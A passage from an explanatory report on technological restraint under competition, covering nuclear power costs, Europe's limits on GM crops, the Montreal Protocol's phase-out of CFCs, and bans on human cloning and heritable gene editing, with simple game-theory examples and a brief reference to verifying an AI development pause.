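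Most of these are promises and offers of money, and earlier ones led to little. In the 2000s the industry claimed that new designs would cost $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt and take no more than four years to build. These claims persuaded the American and British governments to back large reactors, according to the Cato Institute's *Next Nuclear Renaissance*. The two reactors at Vogtle cost $35 billion instead of $14 billion and were finished seven years late, their former project director wrote in the Washington Examiner. Another company abandoned two reactors in South Carolina in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Some American owners are now restarting closed plants, which adds electricity but gives builders little practice in constructing new ones.

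Liu and colleagues counted more than 30 reactors under construction in China in 2025. Plumer and Stevens (2025) report in *How China raced ahead of the US on nuclear power* that this was nearly as many as in the rest of the world combined. Chinese builders usually finish a reactor in five or six years, about half the time it takes in France or the United States. Many of their reactors derive from American and French designs, so restraint in the United States did not keep the technology from a rival.

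American builders would have to regain experience their predecessors had in the 1960s. CSIS's *AI Makes Nuclear Viable, Not Yet Inevitable* recommends repeating the Vogtle design, because its builders have already trained workers and found suppliers. It cites an estimate that the next one could cost at least 25 per cent less. Vogtle cost about $6,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, before interest, according to figures from the Institute for Progress. A 25 per cent cut would bring that to about $4,500, while plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less.

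## Genetically modified crops in Europe

European farmers plant almost no genetically modified (GM) crops, which carry genes inserted by scientists. Farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina plant them on most of their soybean and maize land. Grain is cheap to ship, so European farms compete with farms in these countries far more directly than American ports compete with Rotterdam.

### What the crops do and what farmers gain

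Nearly all commercial GM crops are insect-resistant, herbicide-tolerant, or both. Insect-resistant crops produce a protein that kills certain insects, using a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024* (Brookes, 2026) reports that GM varieties made up about three-quarters of the world's soybean and cotton area in 2024, but only 32 per cent of the maize area and 25 per cent of the area under canola, a type of rapeseed.

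*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies of farms and field trials around the world. The table gives the average difference between GM and conventional crops, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | All GM crops | Insect-resistant | Herbicide-tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | +22% (16 to 27) | +25% (18 to 31) | +9% (2 to 17) |
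| Pesticide quantity | −37% (−48 to −26) | −42% (−52 to −31) | +2% (−20 to 25) |
| Farmer's profit | +68% (46 to 90) | +69% (46 to 91) | +64% (−25 to 153) |

Profit here means revenue minus variable costs such as seed and spraying, and it can rise by a much larger percentage than yield. Suppose a farmer spends 70 on a harvest and sells it for 100, making a profit of 30. If GM seed raises the harvest by a fifth at the same total cost, profit rises by two-thirds, to 50.

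European farmers would probably gain less than these averages. Other things being equal, yield gains were 14 percentage points higher in developing countries than in rich ones, and profit gains 60 points higher. Farmers in the tropics often lose more of their crop to pests, so they have more to gain from pest-resistant crops.

Klümper and Qaim found no significant difference in results between industry-funded studies and others, although some critics suspect that industry money inflates results. Selection is a more serious problem, because the first farmers to buy an expensive new seed may be the most skilled, or may plant it on their best land. Subramanian (2023), in *Sustainable agriculture and GM crops*, tried to correct for this using data on individual plots in one Indian district. He found that in the most recent decade Bt cotton had no effect on profits and had become more sensitive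 to pests. Data from one district can't overturn a worldwide average, but they suggest that early gains may fade.

*Biosafety Regulatory Reviews and Leeway to Operate* summarises a review by the American National Academies, which found little evidence of environmental harm from GM crops and consistent evidence of less insect damage. The academies also found no sign in national data that GM crops had made American yields grow faster. Brookes, who works for a consultancy, puts the average gain to farmers since 1996 at $106 a hectare. He acknowledges that he had to apply the results of some early studies to later years, which may overstate the benefit.

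### From an informal freeze to national bans

The EU approved several GM crops in the 1990s, including MON810, an insect-resistant maize, in 1998. Public opposition was growing by then, partly because mad cow disease had damaged trust in food regulators. The EU approved no new GM crops from October 1998 until May 2004, though no law required this freeze. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, announced that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products.

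The EU then wrote those rules. A 2001 directive required a risk assessment before anyone released a GM organism, and monitoring afterwards. Regulations in 2003 required labels on food and feed made from GM crops, but exempted accidental traces of up to 0.9 per cent.

The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all export GM crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003 about the EU's freeze on approving them. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the freeze had caused "undue delay" in breach of trade rules. It also ruled against bans that six member states had imposed on crops the EU had already approved, because the governments had not based them on proper risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe, and it did not deny the EU's right to require approval for each one.

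The ruling therefore obliged the EU to make decisions, but could not oblige anyone to plant the crops. The EU had already resumed approvals, mostly for imports. Canada and Argentina later settled for regular talks, and the United States suspended its request to retaliate. The exporters never penalised Europe for not adopting the crops, the reverse of the penalty T on adopters, heavily enough to change what European farmers planted.

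In 2015 the EU made national bans on GM crops easier to defend by letting member states forbid a crop for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without showing that it is dangerous. Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA* (2021), an extract from an American government report, reports that 19 countries had banned MON810 in all or part of their territory. Also in 2015, the European Parliament rejected a proposal to let member states restrict imported GM food and feed in a similar way.

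MON810 maize is still the only GM crop that EU farmers may grow. According to Inf'OGM, a French organisation critical of GM crops, its area fell from 136,338 hectares in 2016 to 100,927 in 2021, or 0.7 per cent of the EU's maize. *Les cultures transgéniques en voie de disparition dans l'UE* (Noisette, 2024) reports that by 2023 Spain and Portugal, the last two growers, had fewer than 50,000 hectares between them. Portugal's agricultural authority, DGAV (2026), recorded just 575 hectares there in 2025. Meanwhile the world's GM crop area reached a record 216 million hectares, according to *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* (AgriBusiness Global, 2026).

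MON810 is legal in Spain, so bans cannot explain its decline there. Even in 2021, nearly four-fifths of Spanish maize was conventional. Part of the later decline came from a shrinking maize area, and MON810 is an old product that helps only where the pests it targets are common. Europe is also not unusual in growing GM crops on so little land, since Inf'OGM reports that Brazil, the United States, Argentina and Canada had 85 per cent of the world's GM area in 2024.

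Romania is clearer evidence of suppression. Its farmers grew herbicide-tolerant soybeans from 1999 to 2006, and Brookes estimates that higher yields earned them about $36 a hectare, on top of savings on weed control. They had to stop when Romania joined the EU in 2007, because the EU had not approved the crop for cultivation. Dobrescu (2025), in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, reports that most Romanian farmers still regard biotechnology as a useful way to manage risk. The farmers lost soybean income, but their country gained access to a market worth far more.

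### Why open trade did not end the restraint

Europe restricts growing GM crops much more than using them. It imports tens of millions of tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, mostly from countries where GM varieties dominate, and feeds them to pigs, poultry and cattle. The European Commission still approves GM crops for import, including another maize in September 2025 (Castaldi, 2025, *European Commission Authorizes Another GE Crop for Import*). This pattern is common, with imports accounting for 74 per cent of GM approvals worldwide between 1992 and 2024 (de Grazia, Rada and Graff, *Diffusion of Genetically Modified Crop Technology*).

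The EU imports GM feed, so a Danish pig farmer can buy much the same feed as an American one. If the EU had banned GM feed, its livestock farmers would have had to pay more than their foreign rivals, and they would have had a strong reason to fight the ban. Imports removed much of that pressure. They also limit the effect of Europe's restraint on growing GM crops, since Brazil and Argentina grow GM soybeans for European animals.

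In food trade, an abstainer loses less than its rival gains, contrary to the assumption in the two-country example. Brookes estimates that GM seed added 99 million tonnes to world harvests in 2024, and a larger harvest tends to lower prices. Lower prices hurt European maize growers but help livestock farmers and other buyers. The competitive gain g that Europe gives up is therefore smaller than the benefit to foreign farmers.

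Subsidies protect the growers who do lose by not planting GM crops. The EU spends about a third of its budget on agriculture, much of it on payments that average more than €200 a hectare, roughly twice Brookes's average figure for the gain from GM crops. Farmers receive these payments whichever seed they plant, so the payments help those without GM seed stay in business but don't make conventional seed more attractive. European taxpayers therefore cover some of the cost of abstaining.

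Retailers also made GM crops less attractive to grow, since farmers gain little from a cheaper crop that shops refuse to stock. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes. It cost less than ordinary purée and sold well at first. The chains withdrew it in 1999, when competition between supermarkets was rewarding those that removed GM ingredients from their own brands.

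Labelling law helps explain why retailers rejected GM ingredients while GM feed remained common. A biscuit containing GM soya needs a label, but meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM soya do not. Shoppers who object to GM food can easily avoid labelled ingredients, but most cannot tell which animal products came from GM-fed animals.

Europe's restraint on growing GM crops also discouraged companies from developing them there. De Grazia and colleagues cite an average cost of $115 million to develop and commercialise a GM crop, which a company can hardly recover from sales in a few Spanish provinces. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stopped developing GM crops intended solely for the European market. Europe's restraint probably hurt seed companies and researchers more than it hurt most farmers.

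### How a large importer spreads its restraint

A country that sells food to Europe may avoid GM crops even if its own people would accept them, for fear that a buyer will reject a shipment or that GM grain will mix with conventional grain. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg has argued since the early 2000s that this fear, together with European aid and campaigning, kept GM crops out of much of Africa.

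Namibia, for example, stopped buying South African maize for cattle feed around 2000, because the maize might be GM and Namibia wanted to protect its beef sales to Europe. European farmers were feeding GM soya to their own cattle at the time, and the EU did not require labels on the beef. Namibia was responding to what it thought European buyers wanted, which was stricter than what EU law required.

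In 2002, during a food crisis that affected more than two million Zambians, Zambia's government refused American maize because some of it was GM. It cited possible health risks and the danger that farmers would plant the grain and contaminate crops for export to Europe. Zimbabwe, Malawi and Mozambique faced the same shortage and agreed to accept the maize if it was milled first, so that farmers could not plant it. Zambia refused even milled maize, so fear for its exports cannot fully explain the decision.

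The EU influenced these countries just by being a valuable customer. It did not need a treaty restricting trade with adopters, like the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade in ozone-depleting chemicals. But its influence has limits. South Africa has grown GM maize since the late 1990s and still sells fruit and wine to Europe. Burkina Faso adopted Bt cotton in 2008 and abandoned it several years later, but mainly because the fibres were too short to fetch a good price. Attributing every African country's lack of GM crops to Europe would therefore overstate its influence.

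Some of the remaining resistance is weakening. Kenya's government lifted a ten-year ban on GM food in 2022, although opponents challenged the decision in court. AgriBusiness Global reports that Ghana began growing GM cowpeas in 2025. West Africans eat most of the cowpeas they grow, so Ghana risks few European sales by planting GM ones.

### The dispute over the human cost

Nobody has a reliable count of deaths from Zambia's refusal. Aid agencies found other food, though replacing the maize took time and money. Estimates of deaths from slower adoption are also uncertain. The economist Justus Wesseler and colleagues estimated in 2017 that Kenya could have saved between 440 and 4,000 lives by introducing insect-resistant maize in 2006. Neither figure separates the effect of Europe's influence from that of Kenya's own politics.

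Golden Rice is the best-known example. Scientists in Switzerland and Germany announced it in 2000, after adding genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A can blind children and makes them more likely to die of infections. In 2014 Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade because of the delay, which they blamed on opposition to GM crops.

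This estimate assumes the rice was available from the early 2000s, which is optimistic. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and researchers published a much richer one only in 2005. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that breeding problems had delayed the rice more than activists had. In field trials it had yielded less than the varieties farmers already grew. Children can also get vitamin A from capsules and other foods, so the benefit of the rice depends on how many children don't get enough from those sources.

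The Philippines approved Golden Rice for commercial growing in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024 after Greenpeace and a Filipino farmers' network brought a case. Farmers had already begun to plant the rice by then, so the opponents were directly responsible for this part of the delay. Responsibility for the first decade of delay is much harder to divide.

### The European law on new genomic techniques

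Newer techniques let breeders change a plant's DNA at a chosen place, often without adding a gene from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with these techniques fell under the 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms, so a small edit needed the same approval as a foreign gene.

The EU has now relaxed that position. Parliament passed a new regulation on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201 (Food Ingredients First, *NGT update*, 2026). It entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the old rules cover these plants until then (European Commission, 2026). Even if the timetable holds, the 2018 ruling will have kept small edits under the full GM rules for ten years.

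The European Union regulation *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) creates two categories. Category 1 is for plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. For these plants, breeders may delete any amount of DNA, but may replace or insert no more than 20 of its chemical letters at a time. They may also insert longer sequences from plants that could crossbreed with the crop, subject to further conditions. They may make at most 20 changes to each copy of the genome.

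Once officials have confirmed that a plant is in category 1, breeders can sell it much like any other variety. The seed needs a label, but the food does not. Organic farmers may not use it, and member states cannot ban its cultivation as they can with GM crops. All other plants made with these techniques fall into category 2 and still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labels. Member states may still ban their cultivation.

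The law's first article lists "enhancing innovation, sustainability and competitiveness" among its aims, and the preamble refers to the competitiveness of European food and farming "at Union and world level". The Council, which represents the member states, also wanted to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026). De Grazia and colleagues note that the United States and Argentina already regulated edited crops more lightly, so breeders there had an advantage over European ones.

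Another reason was the difficulty of enforcement. According to the preamble, laboratories cannot distinguish some edited plants from conventional ones, whereas they can usually detect a gene from another species. Importers could have brought in edited grain without anyone being able to prove it, while the EU restrained its own breeders.

The change falls far short of giving in to competition. The regulation leaves the rules for crops with genes from other species unchanged, and it excludes from category 1 any plant edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide. Almost all the GM crops that Europe's competitors grow have one or both of these traits.

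## Ozone-depleting chemicals and the Montreal Protocol

In September 1987, 24 countries agreed to cut back on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators around the world and brought in billions of dollars. Their treaty, the Montreal Protocol, now has 198 members, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, and they have given up nearly all the uses it restricts. The members gave up CFCs together and threatened to cut off part of their trade with any country that refused, whereas the European Union restricted GM crops at home and let its trading partners grow them.

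### What CFCs do to the ozone layer

CFCs do not burn, are not very poisonous and hardly react with anything, which made them well suited to refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. This stability also lets them survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, which begins about 7 miles up. There, according to SciTechDaily's *This Year's Antarctic Ozone Hole Was Shockingly Small* (2025), strong ultraviolet light breaks the molecules apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so when it thins, more of that light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. CFCs spread around the globe, so each country's emissions harm every other country, like the harm H in the two-country example.

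The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland first suggested in 1974 that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer. The United States then accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use. Sunstein (2011), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reports that American consumers responded by cutting their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. The American government banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration and foam, and many other countries kept using CFC sprays.

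In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which calls on them to share research about the ozone layer but does not require them to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station was about a third thinner than in earlier decades. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before researchers had proved that CFCs caused this "ozone hole".

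### The agreement of 1987 and its tightening

The United States proposed a 95 per cent cut in CFCs. The European Community, led by France, Italy and the United Kingdom, preferred to freeze them at existing levels and wait for more evidence. Sunstein attributes Britain's caution to concern for Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a large British producer. The two sides compromised on a 50 per cent cut by 1998 and a freeze, starting in 1992, on halons, a related group of chemicals found in fire extinguishers.

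Members then tightened the treaty repeatedly. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, counts seven adjustments and amendments by 1998. Rich countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. The Montreal Protocol's cuts are permanent, whereas the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, set limits for only five years. Barrett argues that five-year limits are unsuited to producing lasting change, because a new coal plant lasts 40 or 50 years and much other energy and transport infrastructure lasts even longer.

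Some of the substitutes later had to be restricted too. Many firms replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which still damage ozone, or with HFCs, which don't damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2007 the protocol's members agreed to phase out HCFCs sooner. In 2016 they adopted the Kigali Amendment, which commits countries to cut their use of HFCs by 80 per cent by 2047, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). By November 2026, 176 of the 198 members had ratified the amendment, allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports.

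The latest published United Nations assessment, as summarised in UNEP's *Scientific assessment ozone layer depletion 2022* (2022), confirms that countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances they banned. The Ozone Secretariat puts this at about 1.8 million tonnes, weighted by how much ozone each substance can destroy, and says most of the remainder is HCFCs. The next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

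The ozone layer recovers much more slowly than CFC production falls, because the chemicals stay in the air for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) projects that the layer will return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The size of the ozone hole also varies with the weather. In 2026 it was the largest in a decade, which The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) attributes to unusually strong polar winds. Paul Newman, who leads NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

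### Schedules, money and trade rules

The treaty limits both how much of each substance a country makes and how much it consumes, where

consumption = production + imports − exports.

The Montreal Protocol defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 consumes 70. If the treaty had limited only production, a member could have closed its CFC factories and bought the same chemicals from a non-member. The limit on consumption prevents much of this.

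The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries more time to cut their use of CFCs. They used few in 1987, but their demand was growing, and producers could have moved there if the treaty had left them out. They could also fairly have objected to making the same cuts as richer countries, on the grounds that richer countries had caused the damage. The treaty let them increase their use up to a set level for ten years to meet "basic domestic needs", then required them to halve it over the next ten. Members later replaced this with a full phase-out for all countries, with later deadlines for poorer ones.

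Since 1990, rich countries have also paid poorer countries' compliance costs through the treaty's Multilateral Fund. The fund began with $240 million and had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. It now pays mostly for work on HCFCs and HFCs. In November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, down from the $965 million provided for the previous three years. Only $360 million of the $695 million is new money. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated that the fund would need at least $1.23 billion for 2027 to 2029.

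The treaty's main penalty is a ban on trade with non-members in controlled substances and products that contain them. A country outside the treaty could make CFC refrigerators but could not sell them to any member. The negotiators also considered extending the ban to products made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. Experts judged this impractical, and members never adopted it.

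### Why the trade ban made joining worthwhile

Barrett reports that members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough. Such threats often fail because carrying them out hurts the country that makes them. But refusing a non-member's CFC refrigerators would have protected a member's manufacturers from a competitor that had not paid for the switch. It would also have kept CFC production from moving abroad and undoing the member's own cuts. Because members had good reason to carry out the threat, non-members had good reason to believe it.

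Barrett contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol. Its penalty required a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But enforcement depended on the violator's cooperation, because each country had to consent to its own limit for that period. It could insist on a looser limit or miss the target again.

The two-country example shows how an outside penalty changes the choice. The competitive gain is still 30 and the harm 20, so a country that adopts alone would earn 60 without a penalty. Suppose a country that abstains can impose a penalty of 15 on one that adopts, without losing anything itself.

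| | B abstains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 0, B earns 45 |
| **A adopts** | A earns 45, B earns 0 | A earns 10, B earns 10 |

If B abstains, A earns 50 by abstaining and 45 by adopting, so it abstains. If B adopts, A earns 10 by adopting and nothing by abstaining, so it adopts. Nobody imposes the penalty when both adopt, because a country that uses the technology has no reason to shut out the other's products. Both abstaining and both adopting are therefore stable outcomes, since in either case neither country gains by changing its choice alone.

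Game theorists call this a coordination game. Choosing which side of the road to drive on is another example, but drivers do equally well on either side. These countries earn five times as much if both abstain as if both adopt, so the treaty has to get them to the better outcome and reassure each that the other will stay there. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, caution that linking trade to a shared problem produces a coordination game "at best". If the penalty were only 5, for instance, a lone adopter would earn 55, and the prisoner's dilemma would return.

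With many countries, the penalty depends on how much of the world market the members control. Suppose a country still gains a net 10 by adopting, but would lose 15 if every other country refused its products, and proportionally less if only some did. It does better by abstaining and joining the treaty once members make up more than two-thirds of its market, because two-thirds of 15 is 10. Each additional member then increases the loss for countries that stay out. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes such a tipping point in the refrigerant market, which shrank for non-members as more countries joined.

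The negotiators made it easier to get past this point by having the treaty take effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. (The example uses the same share by coincidence.) The first countries to ratify therefore did not risk having to give up CFCs while most of the market kept using them.

### The illegal production of CFC-11

CFC-11 was one of the most common CFCs, and manufacturers used much of it to make foam. Reported production had ended by 2010. Old foam and equipment would keep leaking the gas for decades, but total emissions should have fallen every year.

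*Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) describes how scientists discovered that emissions of CFC-11 had risen instead of falling. Two networks of remote stations measure the gas in the air around the world. Its concentration fell by 0.8 per cent a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only about 0.5 per cent a year from 2014 to 2018. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a source in the north. Scientists published the finding in 2018 and estimated that emissions had averaged 67,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2016, about 13,000 more than from 2002 to 2012.

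Scientists can locate a source more precisely using nearby stations, which record a spike whenever the wind brings polluted air. Measurements downwind of eastern China showed that emissions there had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, or roughly 60 per cent of the global increase, give or take 40 percentage points. Few other regions have such stations, so the origin of the rest is uncertain. Several lines of evidence indicated that factories were making new CFC-11, and that the rise was not simply due to old foam leaking faster. EIA (2021) reports that its investigations had exposed massive illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese makers of polyurethane foam.

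Emissions fell soon after the discovery became public. Global emissions in 2019 were 18,000 tonnes lower than in 2018, back to about the level of 2008 to 2012. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the fall. The timing suggests that exposure and China's subsequent inspections of foam factories ended most of the illegal production. Other members did not cut off trade with China.

Chipperfield and colleagues put total excess CFC-11 emissions between 2012 and 2019 at 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how much old foam and equipment would have leaked anyway. The researchers estimate that the excess will delay the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and 0.5 to 3.1 years over the Antarctic. The delay will be longer if much of the illegal CFC-11 has yet to leak from foam.

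The trade ban did little to prevent this because it targeted countries outside the treaty, and China was a member. A government can have good reason to stay in the treaty while some of its factories profit from breaking it. The factories also escaped punishment while nobody noticed. In the two-country example, where a lone adopter gains a net 10, a penalty of 15 deters adoption only if the chance of detection is above two-thirds.

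Detection took about five years even though CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere. Anyone verifying a pause in AI development would lack that advantage. Other gaps in monitoring remain. KT Press reports that the HFC-23 emissions countries declare differ from those scientists infer from atmospheric measurements. In November 2025, the protocol's members adopted a decision on improving regional monitoring, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

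The treaty's exemption for ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals may do more damage than the illegal CFC-11. Reimann, Western and colleagues explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that the exemption was based on an assumption that only 0.5 per cent of this material would escape. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), they found that about 3.6 per cent now escapes, and that this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. At current rates, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. The treaty's members discussed the exemption in November 2025 but could not agree on what to do.

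### Whether it was an easy case

*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* argues that the ozone problem was easier to solve than it looks. Anyone could understand the danger of skin cancer, scientists broadly agreed on the cause, and reasonable substitutes existed. For most countries the calculated benefits exceeded the costs, and some influential countries would have gained even if they had acted alone.

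In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained $1,373 billion for the same cost. By these estimates, its own share of the harm, H, was far larger than its competitive gain, g, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma and would have done better to give up CFCs whatever other countries did.

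These estimates are rough. They count cancers as far ahead as 2165, and Sunstein notes that the EPA may have had an interest in making the agreement look desirable. But even if the EPA overstated the benefits of acting alone tenfold, those benefits would still have been more than six times the cost. The United States also had a strong reason to want a treaty, since about $2,200 billion of its expected benefit depended on other countries' cuts.

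CFC producers also stood to gain from the treaty. Barrett points out that they were best placed to make the substitutes, and that the treaty opened a market for these while closing the one for CFCs. American industry began to change its position in 1986, apparently because it had made progress on substitutes. DuPont, an American company and the largest CFC producer, supported international limits from that year and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. A treaty suited DuPont better than a purely American ban, which would have let foreign producers go on selling CFCs to the rest of the world.

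The producers' interest in substitutes is only part of the explanation. ICI was also in a position to develop them, yet the British government resisted strong limits for ICI's sake. The substitutes were also partly a result of regulation. Few customers would pay more for a new coolant while CFCs were cheap and legal, so producers had little reason to invest in one. The treaty assured producers of a growing market for substitutes. Restrictions on CFCs created orders for them, whereas restrictions on nuclear power cut orders and kept builders from learning how to lower costs. Barrett thinks protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight.

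The objection applies least to poorer countries, where cheap refrigeration was very valuable and many people still lacked it. India planned to expand its CFC production and at first resisted joining the Protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich countries had agreed to pay for the switch. This suggests that the money mattered, but the market open to non-members was also shrinking in those years, so it is impossible to tell from the dates how much the trade ban contributed.

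Even India and China were giving up only a particular set of chemicals. A country that joined paid somewhat more for cooling but kept its refrigerators and lost no important capability. A treaty against refrigeration itself would have needed a far larger penalty, which is harder to threaten convincingly. Barrett raises this problem for climate treaties, where the cuts are much more expensive and fossil fuels go into nearly everything traded. He warns that trade restrictions severe enough to enforce such a treaty might not be credible, and could start a trade war if imposed.

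## Human cloning and heritable gene editing

No country has threatened trade sanctions over human cloning, as the Montreal Protocol's members did over CFCs, and no worldwide treaty forbids it. Yet there has been no verified case of human cloning in the thirty years since scientists first cloned a sheep from an adult cell. One scientist edited the genes of human embryos that became children, and he went to prison. Even Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize write that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample".

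### Copying a person and editing an embryo

To clone an animal, a scientist removes an egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all of the egg's DNA, and replaces it with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal to be copied. An electric pulse or a chemical then makes the egg start dividing. In reproductive cloning, the scientist transfers the embryo to a womb, and the newborn is much like an identical twin of the original, born years later. In therapeutic cloning, scientists take stem cells from the embryo for research or treatment instead of transferring it to a womb.

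Heritable editing starts with an embryo that has two genetic parents. A scientist adds molecules that find and change a chosen stretch of its DNA. If the embryo becomes a child, the change can end up in the child's eggs or sperm and pass to later generations. Gene therapies for sickle cell disease, by contrast, edit only some of a patient's blood-forming cells.

Early tools made embryo editing dangerous. CRISPR-Cas9, which laboratories have used since about 2012, cuts both strands of the DNA. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that several studies of human embryos found large unintended changes after such cuts, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome.

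### Dolly and the bans on cloning

The Roslin Institute in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. The team had started with 277 eggs and produced one lamb. Within weeks, President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning and asked private laboratories not to attempt it. Nineteen European countries signed an agreement against human cloning in January 1998, and Japan and Britain passed laws against it in 2000 and 2001. The US Congress debated a ban several times but never enacted one.

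A few people said they would clone humans anyway. Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, announced in December 2002 that a cloned girl had been born, but it never let independent scientists test her DNA.

The United Nations began work on a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. Governments agreed that nobody should clone a baby, but some also wanted to outlaw therapeutic cloning, which others were already funding or licensing. In March 2005 they settled for a declaration that called on countries to prohibit all human cloning "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". It passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. According to the United Nations record of the debate, Britain, China and India voted against it even though they opposed reproductive cloning. Several governments pointed out that the declaration was not legally binding.

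The treaty failed even though governments agreed on its original purpose. They disagreed about stem cell research, where a country could hope for medical and commercial results within a few years. This roughly fits the competition argument, although many objections to therapeutic cloning were religious.

### The births of 2018

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR-Cas9. Their father carried HIV, so he had tried to disable CCR5, a gene the virus usually needs to enter cells. Clinics can already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm before fertilisation. The girls therefore bore the risks of editing for very little medical benefit.

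Scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, the organisers of an international summit that week called the risks of such trials too great but thought it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them. In 2019, other prominent scientists, including Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, called for a moratorium on heritable editing but still supported laboratory research on embryos.

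China had forbidden the procedure only in guidelines, which *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* describes as less enforceable than laws, and these failed to stop He. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. It also disclosed the birth of a third edited child. The experiment led China to make it a specific crime in 2021 to implant an edited or cloned human embryo.

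### How restraint works without a treaty

Much of the restraint on heritable gene editing comes from national rules. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) examined the policies of 106 countries. Seventy prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five more prohibited it with possible exceptions, and 31 had no clear prohibition, though none explicitly allowed it. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns for such limits, suggests in *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries* that a global agreement could therefore be within reach. The failure of the cloning treaty is a reason for caution, and the survey left out nearly half the world's countries.

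A rogue scientist working alone would find it hard to exploit those gaps. Cloning a person would take human eggs, an embryologist who can handle them under a microscope, women willing to carry the pregnancies and a clinic to look after them. If it took as many eggs as Dolly did, and each donor gave about a dozen, the scientist would need more than twenty donors. Most people with the right skills work in fertility clinics or universities, where they have a lot to lose.

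In Britain, for example, a fertility clinic needs a licence from a national regulator and would risk its whole business by implanting an edited embryo. The United States has no such licensing system and no federal criminal ban. Since 2015, Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to consider applications for trials that would start a pregnancy with edited embryos. Nobody may legally run such a trial without the FDA's permission, so the rule works as a ban as long as Congress keeps renewing it.

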